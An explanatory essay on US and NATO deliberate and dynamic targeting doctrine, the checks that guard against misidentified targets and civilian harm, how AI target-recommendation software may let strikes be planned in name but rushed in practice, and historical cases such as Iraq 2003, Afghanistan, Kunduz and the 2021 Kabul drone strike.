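# How automation affects the distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting

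## What is the difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting?

The armed forces of the United States and NATO choose and strike targets in two ways, called deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting means planning and striking targets that a staff knows about early enough to include in an operation's scheduled plan. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that a force identifies, or selects for action, too late for the current plan. For example, an air force uses deliberate targeting when it bombs a bridge at a time set in its orders after weeks of preparation, and dynamic targeting when it diverts an aircraft to strike a convoy that a drone has just spotted.

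In deliberate targeting, planning gives people time to check what a building is, who uses it and whether the law protects it. Dynamic targeting leaves less time for these checks, which commanders accept in order to hit a target before the opportunity passes. Militaries developed both procedures around the pace at which human staffs work. Software that analyses surveillance data and recommends targets (an AI decision-support system) can now produce recommendations faster than staffs can examine them. This casts doubt on the old assumption that planned strikes have been properly checked.

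The fullest public account of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018), which sets out how the U.S. military services should select and strike targets together. No later edition appears to be public. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which covers the same subject for air forces, marks the joint publication as accessible only with a military identity card. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

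Under the 2018 definition, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for some action. It can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible ("virtual"). The action can be bombing, but it can also be jamming a radio or talking to a moderate leader. The U.S. Air Force stresses that nothing is worth striking merely because it exists. A target matters only as far as it supports something the enemy can do and the commander needs to stop.

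### A bunker known for years

In an imaginary case, analysts have known for years about an underground bunker from which an enemy directs its air defences, and war now seems likely. The bunker passes through the joint targeting cycle, the six-phase process that governs both deliberate and dynamic targeting.

In the first phase, the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in the operation, sets objectives and priorities and decides who may approve targets. Here one objective is to stop the enemy from coordinating its air defences.

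In the second phase, target development, analysts build a documented case for what a target is, what it does, where it is and what effect a strike would have. They begin with the whole air-defence system and work down to the bunker, asking how much the system depends on it, whether another post could take over, and how soon. They keep the answers in an electronic folder, along with the exact points at which weapons should hit. Reviewers then examine the case, and a board decides whether the bunker may go on a list of approved targets. One of the commands under the joint force commander, usually the air, land or maritime component, nominates it for a particular period. A staff then merges all nominations into a single prioritized list.

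In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons would be effective, how many are needed, and how much harm to expect around the target. In the fourth, the commander approves, rejects or amends the priority list, planners assign forces to it, and orders go out. In the fifth, the unit that receives the order plans and flies its mission after confirming that the bunker still matters to the objectives and that its location is accurate. The sixth phase, assessment, covers what the strike damaged, how well the weapons worked, and whether to strike again.

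The phases are less strictly ordered than this description suggests, and some steps run at the same time. The cycle as a whole also has no fixed length. *Targeting* (1997), an earlier manual for all four services from the Air Land Sea Application Center, gave a range from a few minutes, for missile defence, to several months, for the national nuclear war plan. The joint targeting cycle therefore cannot by itself separate deliberate from dynamic targeting. That distinction comes from a different process, which runs on a fixed schedule.

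### The day's orders as the cut-off

Air staffs have to coordinate the fuel, crews, weapons, tankers and airspace for each mission in advance. They do this through the air tasking cycle, a recurring process that turns approved targets into one day's orders for aircraft and missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give a notional timeline of 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of execution. They say the air tasking cycle has fixed time horizons, unlike the joint targeting cycle, which has flexible ones.

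Because each order takes about three days to prepare and a new one starts every day, at least five are usually in progress at once. While crews fly today's order, one part of the staff assesses an earlier one, another writes tomorrow's, a third matches aircraft to targets for the day after, and a fourth considers objectives for 72 hours ahead and beyond. To be hit on Thursday, the bunker has to be added to the priority list while Thursday's order is still being planned.

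Deliberate targeting handles planned targets, which are those included in an order before it takes effect. Dynamic targeting handles targets that come up during the current execution period, usually 24 hours, and cannot wait for a later order. The Joint Chiefs call timing "the primary factor" in deciding between the two.

A target can miss the cut-off even if planners already know about it. The priority list often holds more targets than the force can strike in a day, so planners draw a line across it where they expect resources to run out. Suppose a bunker falls just below Thursday's line, and on Thursday morning an intercepted call indicates that the enemy's air-defence commander is inside. If the force then strikes the bunker, the strike is dynamic, even though planners have had a target folder on it for years.

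### Four types of target

Each kind of targeting covers two types of target.

| Type | Kind of targeting | What the staff knows beforehand | What the current plan holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Deliberate | The target and its location | A strike at a set time |
| On-call | Deliberate | That the target exists, with an expectation of locating it in time | A prepared strike with no set time |
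| Unscheduled | Dynamic | The target, which is already on a target list | No strike in this cycle |
| Unanticipated | Dynamic | Nothing, or nothing that led anyone to expect it there | No strike, and no evaluation yet |

On-call targets involve both kinds of targeting. Staffs plan the action through deliberate targeting, but crews normally carry it out by the dynamic procedure because nobody knows in advance when the target will appear. Unscheduled targets are also close to deliberate targeting. They are already on a list but missed the plan because no one nominated them, they did not make the priority list, or the staff did not expect to be able to reach them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that all targets except unanticipated ones should come from deliberate targeting.

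The term "dynamic" is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone knew about a target beforehand. It covers both the bunker struck on Thursday morning and a vehicle that nobody had seen before that morning, although far more preparation had gone into the bunker strike.

Either kind of targeting can be used against mobile or fixed targets, and the U.S. Air Force considers it a mistake to distinguish the two by whether the target can move. Its planners regard the air tasking cycle as flexible enough for most mobile targets to go through deliberate targeting. For example, a headquarters that changes villages every week can still go into an order if analysts know its habits. A fixed target can require dynamic targeting when there is little time to strike it. If analysts discover in the morning that a warehouse stores weapons, and the weapons leave that night, only a dynamic strike can hit them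 there. Mobility makes dynamic targeting more likely because it shortens the time a target stays in one place.

A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has declared so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that forces may be diverted from other tasks to strike it. The label marks priority and can apply to any of the four types of target. The Air Force gives the example of a bridge that ground troops want destroyed at a precise moment to trap an enemy column. The bridge is a planned target because planners have included it in the order, and it is also time-sensitive. If the column moves faster than expected, the ground commander may ask for a change in the bridge's status, but it remains time-sensitive.

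### A launcher seen an hour ago

In the second imaginary case, a surveillance drone picks up a vehicle in a valley where nobody expected a target, and an analyst thinks it may be a missile launcher. The vehicle is an unanticipated target, and the staff handles it in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

Finding means detecting something and deciding whether it deserves attention. At this point the vehicle is only an "emerging target", and a strike is one of several possible outcomes. The staff may discard it, keep looking, or recognise it as something already in the plan. If there is no hurry, they may hand it over to deliberate targeting. They may also enter it on the no-strike list, which records places and objects that forces may not attack unless those places and objects lose their protection.

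The staff then tries to fix the target, which means confirming its identity, locating it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimating how long it will stay vulnerable. Sensors track it from then on. If they lose it behind a ridge, the staff has to fix it again and may have to find it again first.

Most of the decisions are made in the fourth step, which is itself called "target". Operations staff check that a strike would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no other restriction applies. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, clear the airspace and obtain approval. For a target with no history, they must do in this one step much of the work that the second, third and fourth phases of the larger cycle spread over days or weeks. The Joint Chiefs concede that the step can be time-consuming and allow staffs to begin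 parts of it before earlier steps are finished. A crew then engages the target, and someone makes a first estimate of the result.

All six steps take place within the fifth phase of the joint targeting cycle, mission planning and force execution, and planned targets go through them too. For a planned target such as the bunker, the steps, in the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they may also lead to a change of plan or a cancellation. The practical difference between the two kinds of targeting seems to be that the people on duty at the time of the strike are rechecking a planned target that others have already assessed, whereas they are the only people to have assessed the launcher.

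The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but allow that a dynamic target may be described in less detail before the strike. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, regardless of how long the work took. Much therefore depends on the judgement of whoever decides that the intelligence is sufficient. The services' detailed procedures might narrow that judgement, but the manual that contains them, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is under restricted distribution.

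Staffs can prepare for dynamic strikes. A command that faces a ballistic-missile threat is supposed to keep folders on the missiles in peacetime, and its commander is supposed to decide in advance how much risk to civilians and friendly troops a strike on a launcher would justify. If this staff had expected launchers in the valley and prepared a strike for when they appeared, the vehicle would have been an on-call target, though the hour between sighting and strike might have looked much the same from outside.

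At the other extreme, a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete every targeting step by itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process.

### How the terms changed

The current names date from 2007, and older accounts of strikes use different ones. In 1997, the Air Land Sea Application Center divided targets into "planned" and "immediate", and split the immediate ones into "unplanned" and "unanticipated". Its manual was mainly about "time-critical targets" on land and sea. Like today's time-sensitive targets, these could be planned or immediate. A commander decided which targets were time-critical. If a passing aircraft caught an enemy command vehicle in the open, the vehicle was only a target of opportunity unless a commander had already named such vehicles as a priority.

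The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) kept this scheme and used the term "time-sensitive" targets. Their *Joint Targeting* (2007) made larger changes. It replaced "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic" as the main categories of targeting. It kept "planned" as a description of targets and broadened "targets of opportunity" to include everything previously called "immediate". It also introduced the dynamic targeting steps, initially five, and left assessment to the sixth phase of the targeting cycle. American forces were then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Joint Chiefs explained that recent operations had shown the need for a distinct focus on dynamic targeting.

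The categories changed in meaning as well as in name. In 2002 they described targets, but from 2007 they described the work that a staff does on targets, and the Joint Chiefs added that dynamic targeting could also manage changes to planned targets. By the 2018 edition, "unscheduled" had replaced "unplanned". The new word is more accurate because such a target may already have an extensive folder and lack only a place in the day's orders.

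### Planned in name

Through all these revisions, the distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting has depended, as it did in 1997, on whether a target is identified in time to be included in the plan. This roughly indicated how much scrutiny a target had received when adding one to the plan took days of human work. Before a bunker could be included in an order, for example, someone had to assemble a case for it, which reviewers could then examine.

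A target can be scheduled in advance without being carefully examined. If software recommends two hundred buildings overnight and a staff enters them all in an order before it closes, every one is a scheduled target by the test of timing, even if no analyst spent more than a minute on any of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that deliberate targeting results in properly vetted and validated targets, and in their appendix on automation they warn against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". But a target's place in the order is not evidence that the staff met these expectations.

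Some soldiers already see rushed habits spreading into planning, though they don't mention AI. Rodriguez (2024), an Army warrant officer, warned in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, an article on how divisions plan their fires, that leaders sometimes misread the whole targeting process as "strictly dynamic in nature". Automated target nomination could also lead to rushed planning, even if the strikes were still labeled deliberate. Whether a strike can be deliberate in name but rushed in practice depends first on what the checks in the deliberate process are meant to catch.

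## What does each check in the deliberate process catch?

Suppose an intelligence report identifies a three-storey building in a provincial town as the headquarters of an enemy militia, and a staff plans to bomb it. The plan could be flawed in several ways. The militia may never have used the building (wrong identity), or it may have moved out last year and been replaced by a clinic (changed use). The coordinates may belong to the house next door (wrong place). The building may hold only an archive that the militia could easily do without (no military value). Even if the staff is right about all of these, the attack may kill so many families across the street that it breaks the law (unlawful or excessive harm).

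The deliberate process includes about ten checks against these errors. Each covers only some of the errors, and several of the later checks are done on the assumption that someone has already identified the building correctly.

### Target development

The first check is target development, which analysts carry out for the joint force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into three stages, each requiring a minimum set of information. In basic development, analysts identify the building and describe its function. In intermediate development, they add detail until its target folder meets the command's quality standards, and the building then joins a list of candidate targets. Advanced development adds finer weapon calculations and is required only for targets that a command has nominated or prioritized for a strike. A building can therefore be on a target list for a long time without being ready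 to strike.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction to all commands, warns that careless work at this point can lead staffs to misidentify a target, misjudge its function or importance, aim at the wrong part of it or choose the wrong weapon. Analysts must also record their methods and findings so that others can retrace them. A reviewer who opened the militia headquarters folder should be able to see that everything depends on one report, and how old that report is.

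Target development is also the main protection against strikes that achieve nothing, because analysts are supposed to study the militia as a system before they study any of its buildings. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, teaches that this study must start well before operations begin. One reason is that analysts can't request the right surveillance until they know what information is missing.

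In a crisis, planners may shorten the study of the system, but they must still gather enough intelligence to support vetting and meet the legal requirements for a strike. Unscheduled targets already have a folder, so planners have to do this work on the spot only for unanticipated targets.

### Vetting

In vetting, national intelligence agencies outside the command examine the evidence and give their view of what the building is and what the commander should consider before striking it. Vetting is the check best suited to catching a wrong identity. It can also reveal dual use, where a place serves both military and civilian purposes, as the building would if the militia had kept two rooms above the clinic.

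Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being misdescribed or of having a dual use. They argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from difficult cases. The agencies' replies are meant to make the uncertainty clear, but they do not bind the commander, who remains responsible for the risk of the strike.

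The same publication says deliberate targeting results in properly vetted targets, which is hard to reconcile with vetting being optional. Perhaps "properly" means only that commanders have sent the doubtful cases for review. Even so, a planned target can reach the day's orders without a second agency having looked at it. Selective vetting is reasonable when analysts are scarce, but staff have to suspect a mistake before they request a check, so a target they have confidently misidentified may go unchecked.

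The 2016 instruction provides for expedited vetting, but there is probably no time for even that when the target is a vehicle that a drone spotted an hour ago. The six steps of dynamic targeting also do not include a separate vetting stage. Vetting in a dynamic strike therefore mostly depends on whether someone vetted the target earlier.

### Validation and restrictions

A validation board or similar body then decides whether striking the building would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If so, the building moves from the list of candidates to the joint target list if forces may attack it without special conditions, or to the restricted target list if conditions apply.

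Validation can stop a strike that would be pointless or unlawful even if the board's beliefs about the target were true. It is much less likely to catch a mistake in those beliefs. If the target folder describes a clinic as a militia headquarters, the board may correctly conclude that militia headquarters are lawful targets and that this one matters to the campaign, and so approve a strike on a clinic.

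Restrictions catch harmful ways of attacking valid targets. For example, a headquarters may forbid cluster munitions against a target or require the staff to consult a national agency first. It may also restrict attacks on mobile phone towers because friendly forces use the same network. Exceeding a restriction requires approval from the headquarters that imposed it.

In dynamic targeting, the operations staff on duty answer the board's questions and check for restrictions themselves. Before the operation begins, the joint force commander can also delegate the authority to validate targets. So the check still happens under time pressure, but fewer people take part and they have less to read.

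### The no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the fullest public account of how commands maintain the no-strike list, the record of protected places and objects. The trade publication Defense Daily describes a later edition as classified, so some details may have changed.

A command makes a first draft of the list by searching a military database that American intelligence agencies share. Every facility in the database has a numerical code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 77612 for a mosque, and the command searches for the protected codes. The most sensitive category includes medical facilities, schools, religious sites, embassies, refugee camps and dams. A second category covers places such as homes, markets, food stores and most public utilities.

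The command then adds to the draft. Government departments, allies and other organisations report where they operate, sometimes by telephone or in person, and analysts turn the reports into database entries. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the coding and looks for mistakes, such as inaccurate coordinates for a city centre or one building listed under two names. The commander responsible for the region approves the list and sends it to subordinate units. A command may add a place before verifying it if leaving it off the list would put the place at risk.

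Staffs compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever any of them changes, and they must check every target, including dynamic ones, against the latest no-strike list before an attack. The comparison is quick and among the easiest checks to keep when time is short.

A match on the list is a strong reason to stop, but a building with no match may still be protected, because the list contains only places that someone has found, reported and coded correctly. A clinic that opened last year may have no entry, or the database may still hold the building under its old military code. A clinic in a small town is also more likely to be missing than one in the capital. Where analysts have no target list or designated search area to guide them, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, then other cities from largest to smallest. Towns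 with fewer than 20,000 people come last.

The law of war protects a clinic because it is a clinic, whether or not it is on the list. The 2015 instruction reflects this by directing analysts to search recent imagery for protected places missing from the list. It also directs them to treat places such as schools and clinics on military bases as civilian unless they have confirmed otherwise, and to record these places separately from the base. Chennamkulath (2026) reported in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that when the United States struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the site had changed but the intelligence record had not been updated.

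A listed place can also lose its protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, the regional commander or a designated representative may approve an attack on it. Normally the command first takes the school off the no-strike list, records the date and reason, and places it on a target list under a second, "hostile" code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow forces to skip this paperwork when intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or when troops are taking fire from the place. Skipping it makes sense for troops under attack, but in the urgent-strike case it removes a pause in which someone senior might have questioned the intelligence.

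### Precise location

Once the staff knows which building it wants to hit, a specially certified analyst measures the three-dimensional coordinates of the point where the weapon should strike. This check is meant to catch the wrong-place error, which matters because a guided bomb will go to the coordinates it receives, even if they are for the house next door.

Two errors combine here. One is the weapon's own inaccuracy, and the other is uncertainty about the target's true position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff express each as the radius of a circle that should contain the result nine times out of ten, and combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

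total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

For example, if a weapon has a delivery error of 6 metres and the analyst's location error is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. A weapon with no delivery error would still leave an error of 8 metres, so measuring the location better can improve accuracy more than improving the weapon can.

Measuring a building's position does not establish what is inside it. An analyst can locate a clinic to within a metre while everyone involved believes it is a headquarters. In dynamic targeting, the staff refines the location only as far as the chosen weapon requires. If the target is moving, nobody can be sure where it will be when the weapon arrives.

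### Collateral damage estimation

Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians and civilian property. Before a planned strike, certified analysts estimate it using a five-level method that becomes more detailed as the danger to people nearby increases.

At the first level, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a table based largely on weapons tests and computer models. The radius is large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If the area contains no protected buildings or people, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level and tries to shrink the area by assuming a guided weapon, then a particular weapon and fuze. At the fourth level, the analyst considers how neighbouring buildings are constructed and normally assumes that the bomb will explode underground or inside the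 target, so that its fragments are contained. If protected places still fall within the area, the analyst estimates at the fifth level how many civilians would be killed or injured, using tables of how densely people occupy different kinds of building.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. For the first three levels, the threshold is a less than 10 percent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. For the fourth, it is less than 1 percent structural damage to neighbouring buildings. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and people whose presence cannot be predicted, such as passing drivers and pedestrians.

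At the fifth level, the 2015 instruction had commands compare the estimate with a maximum number of expected civilian casualties, known as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A higher estimate sent the decision to a more senior level. The Pentagon removed this value from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that such a figure was a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much civilian harm was acceptable. Under the 2018 joint doctrine, commanders still refer some targets with high expected harm to the Secretary of Defense or the President, but no one may make that decision from a casualty figure alone. One reason for the change is that a fixed number can be treated as a permitted allowance, but without one a staff can more easily avoid the discussion.

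The estimate has the useful side effect of making someone look at recent imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a 90-day limit on the imagery's age, which a commander may extend to 180 days if there is no sign of change nearby. An analyst without imagery from the past 90 days has to warn the commander of the added risk. But nobody has to update the database record under this rule, so an analyst can place a month-old photograph beside a ten-year-old description of what the building is for.

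The rest of the calculation depends on that description. An analyst who believes that the clinic is purely a headquarters will have no reason to count its patients. The analyst must confirm that someone has positively identified the target, but is not responsible for identifying it. In a footnote, the 2015 instruction reports operational feedback that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. It gives no figures, but if the feedback is right, the most elaborate calculation in the process does little to prevent the most common cause of these incidents.

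When time is short, a forward observer, an air controller or an aircrew may make a "field" estimate, often aloud over the radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode" that increases risk. A field estimate typically excludes the fourth level of analysis. The Joint Chiefs want at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the strike, and they warn against using the estimate as the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

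### Lawyers, the board and the commander

The staff judge advocate, the commander's senior lawyer, advises on the law of war, the rules of engagement and agreements with other countries. This advice should stop attacks on protected places and attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It can also expose weak evidence, since the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to ensure that they attack only military objectives. But the commander makes the decision. The lawyer also relies on the same folder as everyone else, and can judge the clinic correctly only if something in the folder suggests that it might be a clinic.

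Lawyers can help write the rules of engagement before the operation, so hurried strikes still benefit from some of this advice. Operations staff apply the rules to a new target in the time they have, with whatever legal advice they can get.

The joint targeting coordination board looks at the whole campaign. The deputy commander, the director of operations or a component commander usually chairs it, and each component sends representatives. The board reviews the prioritized list, compares the components' plans and takes a last look at the next day's strikes. It can catch a bridge on the air component's list that the army needs to cross, or a target that no longer fits the commander's priorities. Intelligence agencies may also use the meeting to repeat an earlier objection, such as that the strike would destroy a source of information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this especially important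 if validation was long ago.

The board is poorly placed to notice that one building has become a clinic, because its daily agenda covers the entire force and the Joint Chiefs tell it to avoid becoming too involved in tactical decisions. It also deals only with future operations. The operations staff normally handles changes on the day of execution, so a dynamic strike usually bypasses the board, although the board may have set the priorities that the staff is following.

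The final approval of the list, by the commander or someone with delegated authority, is meant to catch misplaced priorities and unacceptable risks. How closely the commander examines each target depends on the length of the list and on what the briefers choose to mention.

For dynamic strikes, commanders try to make as many of these decisions as possible in advance, including how much risk to civilians they will accept and who may authorise an attack. The Joint Chiefs favour giving authority over time-sensitive targets to whichever command post has the best information and direct contact with the crew. They also expect the acceptable risk to vary, so a commander in a major war might accept more danger to civilians to destroy a chemical weapon quickly, while a limited operation might call for slower and more detailed coordination. Deciding in advance saves time and still uses the commander's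 judgement, but that judgement is about a type of target, made before the commander has seen the particular one.

### Renewed checks before the strike

Even a well-prepared target folder goes out of date, so staff and crews recheck a planned target's importance, location and identity before the strike. They also check the target against the latest no-strike list and consider how the strike would affect friendly operations. Identification continues until the weapon hits, and a crew can still call off the attack.

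These checks are the last chance to catch a change in how a target is used, and they work best when the change is visible. A crew may notice a crowd in the courtyard or that a convoy has left, but it is less likely to notice that a building is now used to treat patients if the outside looks the same.

The first and last identifications of an unanticipated target may be only minutes apart, with no earlier finding to compare them with. The table summarises the checks and what tends to happen to each when time is short.

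| Check | Main errors it can catch | Form under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Wrong identity, no military value | Done beforehand for known targets, shortened for unanticipated ones |
| Vetting | Wrong identity, changed or dual use | Done beforehand, expedited or dropped |
| Validation | No military value, unlawful attack | Delegated to operations staff on duty |
| No-strike list | Attack on a listed protected place | Kept, though staff may skip the formal removal of a place |
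| Restricted target list | Harm from a forbidden method of attack | Kept |
| Precise location | Wrong place | Shortened to the accuracy the weapon needs |
| Collateral damage estimation | Excessive harm to people nearby | Shortened, sometimes to a spoken estimate |
| Legal review | Unlawful or excessive harm | Partly done beforehand through the rules of engagement |
| Targeting board | Wrong priority, conflict between components | Dropped, apart from guidance given beforehand |
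| Commander's approval | Wrong priority, unacceptable risk | Delegated within limits set beforehand |
| Renewed checks | Changed use, movement, wrong place | Kept, but merged with the first identification |

### Checks that need time and checks that need labour

Some of these checks are slow because they involve a lot of work. They include comparing a target with the no-strike list, measuring coordinates, drawing hazard areas, trying different weapons, assembling a folder and merging nominations. A staff twice the size can do roughly twice as many in a day. Software can speed them up directly, and the 2015 instruction already provides for automated tools to search the database and estimate collateral damage.

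Other checks are slow because analysts have to wait for evidence. To learn whether people use the building as a clinic, they may need to spend several days watching who comes and goes, which military staffs call a pattern-of-life analysis. If patients arrive only on weekday mornings, an hour of video from a Friday night will not show them, however quickly a computer processes it. New imagery requires a satellite or aircraft to pass over the site in suitable weather. For a second opinion, people at another agency must find time to consider the evidence independently. Software might help them read the file faster, but if they rely on the same database entry and program as the first team, they may repeat its mistake.

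If a drone recorded the building last month, software can search hours of footage in minutes and find patients a tired analyst would have missed. It can also free analysts to request and study new imagery. But it cannot recover what no sensor recorded, such as a clinic that opened after the footage was taken.

Faster nomination can even make the time-dependent checks worse, because every new target competes for the same sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that demand for intelligence collection has generally exceeded supply. Suppose a force can keep ten surveillance drones in the air around the clock. It can watch each site for 24 hours if there are ten nominations a day, but for an average of only 72 minutes if there are two hundred. If software did most of the work, the staff could still complete every folder, measurement and list comparison on time, and the folders might look as thorough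 as before.

A long planning period does not guarantee this kind of evidence either. A target may sit in a database for three years without anyone checking it again, and its use may change in that time. A planned strike is safer than a hurried one only if staffs use the extra time to watch the site.

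## Did hurried strikes harm more civilians than planned ones before AI?

Hurried strikes probably harmed more civilians than planned ones, but nobody seems to have published the figures that would settle the question. Investigators who studied the American air wars in Iraq and Afghanistan traced a large share of civilian deaths to hurried strikes. But two of the most notorious mistaken strikes of the pre-AI period, in Baghdad in 1991 and Belgrade in 1999, were planned.

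### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners estimated civilian harm for their preplanned targets many months in advance. They could not do this for Saddam Hussein and his senior officials, who kept moving. When a report placed one of them in a building, staff had to prepare a strike quickly. The United States launched fifty such strikes and killed none of the intended targets, according to *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report on the invasion.

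Human Rights Watch researchers spent five weeks in Iraq in April and May 2003, visiting dozens of battlefields and bomb sites and conducting more than 200 interviews. Some of the interviews appear in *Accounts From ‘Off Target’* (2003). The researchers studied four of the leadership strikes in detail and counted 42 civilian deaths: one at a farm in south-eastern Baghdad, 17 in Basra, and 6 and 18 in two other Baghdad districts.

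The strike that killed 18 took 45 minutes from the first report that Saddam might be in a house to the impact of four 2,000-pound bombs. The bomber's flight took about 12 of those minutes. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the staff had too little time to estimate collateral damage adequately. The location reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres. The bombs themselves had a published accuracy of 13 metres.

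Haste explains only part of this record. In Basra, the staff appears to have accepted a high level of expected damage because it considered the intended target, Ali Hassan al-Majid, so important. Other urgent strikes did far less harm to civilians. The researchers found no civilian deaths from air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field, except where aircraft used cluster bombs. A tank in open country is easier to recognise than a man inside a house, and usually has fewer civilians nearby. The leadership strikes combined urgency with weak intelligence and crowded neighbourhoods, and the study cannot show how much each contributed to the harm.

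The deaths in the four strikes can't be scaled up to estimate the toll of all fifty, because the researchers concentrated on places where civilians had died. The true total could also be higher than 42, since the researchers could not confirm whom the United States was aiming at in several other deadly strikes, including four that killed 43 people north of Baghdad. The military had no better figures ten years later. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Larry Lewis wrote for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, found no Defense Department assessment of civilian casualties during the invasion.

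Because bomb damage assessment lagged behind the strikes, commanders also kept using a method that had failed every time. A senior official at Central Command, which ran the war, called the assessment process "broken" because it could not keep up with operations.

### Planned and unplanned strikes in Afghanistan

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) comes closest to a direct comparison of hurried and planned strikes. Its researchers built a database of every reported air strike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008, using the U.S. Air Force's daily summaries, and took casualty figures from the United Nations, Afghan organisations, hospitals and the press. They also interviewed villagers, military lawyers and planners.

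| Period | Bombings that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Deadly strikes that may have been planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 1 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 1 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | 119 | 0 |

The two attacks that might count as planned airstrikes are both doubtful cases. The researchers could not establish whether the 2006 attack, which killed four people in a house, was planned. The 2007 attack killed seven people at an Islamic school, but military sources suggested that it involved ground-launched rockets rather than aircraft. Even counting both, planned strikes account for 11 of the 556 deaths.

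These figures count only deadly bombings, and Human Rights Watch did not publish how many strikes of each kind took place overall, so they don't show how often each kind killed civilians. If 2 of the 47 deadly bombings were planned, then planned strikes were less likely to kill civilians than hurried ones as long as they made up more than 2/47, or about 4 percent, of all strikes. That threshold seems low, but the true share is not public, and much of the air war consisted of support for troops in combat.

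According to lawyers at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, someone had to watch the site for hours or days before a planned strike, and the pilot had to identify the target by sight. When ground troops called for help under fire, often the only check was a quick estimate by the controller directing the aircraft. Some of the lawyers said that forces had bombed places without knowing who was there.

Hurried staff can miss information their own side already has, as may have happened in Kapisa province in March 2007. After a rocket attack on an American outpost, troops saw two armed men enter a compound. An aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing nine civilians, including five women and three children. A relative said American soldiers had searched the house the day before and seen women and children inside. If so, American forces had the evidence needed to stop the strike,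 but it did not reach the people making the decision.

The two kinds of strike also took place in different conditions. Troops usually called for unplanned strikes when insurgents had surprised them, so intelligence was poor. Villagers said Taliban fighters forced families to stay in houses the fighters were firing from. Soldiers whose retreat was blocked could not wait for a better moment, as planners could. Some of the extra deaths were therefore due to these conditions and would have occurred even with a faultless procedure.

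The US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a partly redacted study whose team visited Afghanistan twice, found a similar pattern. Most air incidents with civilian casualties occurred in support of a commander on the ground. The study also found that urgent strikes could become safer. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, told his troops to use air power more sparingly, and aircrews began asking more questions before they fired. Civilian casualties from fixed-wing close air support in the first half of 2010 were 73 percent lower than a year earlier, although there were more troops and more operations. The study did not credit the order alone, but the decline suggests that much of the earlier harm was avoidable even when time was short.

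### A hospital in Kunduz and a car in Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 people killed. The charity had sent the military the coordinates of the hospital, which was on the no-strike list.

Central Command published its redacted investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early to answer an urgent call, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. A communications failure then kept them from receiving the missing information in flight. Their intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban reportedly held. After the aircraft moved to avoid a suspected missile, its sensors pointed the crew to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. Before firing,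 they passed its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody recognised them as those of a protected site.

Even the quick comparison with the no-strike list failed. The early take-off left the crew without the list, but headquarters still had it. The investigators also described fatigue and faulty equipment, so haste was one cause among several. Their account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the military investigating itself. The charity asked for an independent inquiry and did not get one.

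The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is harder to blame on a lack of observation. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed one such car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers analysts took for explosives most likely held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

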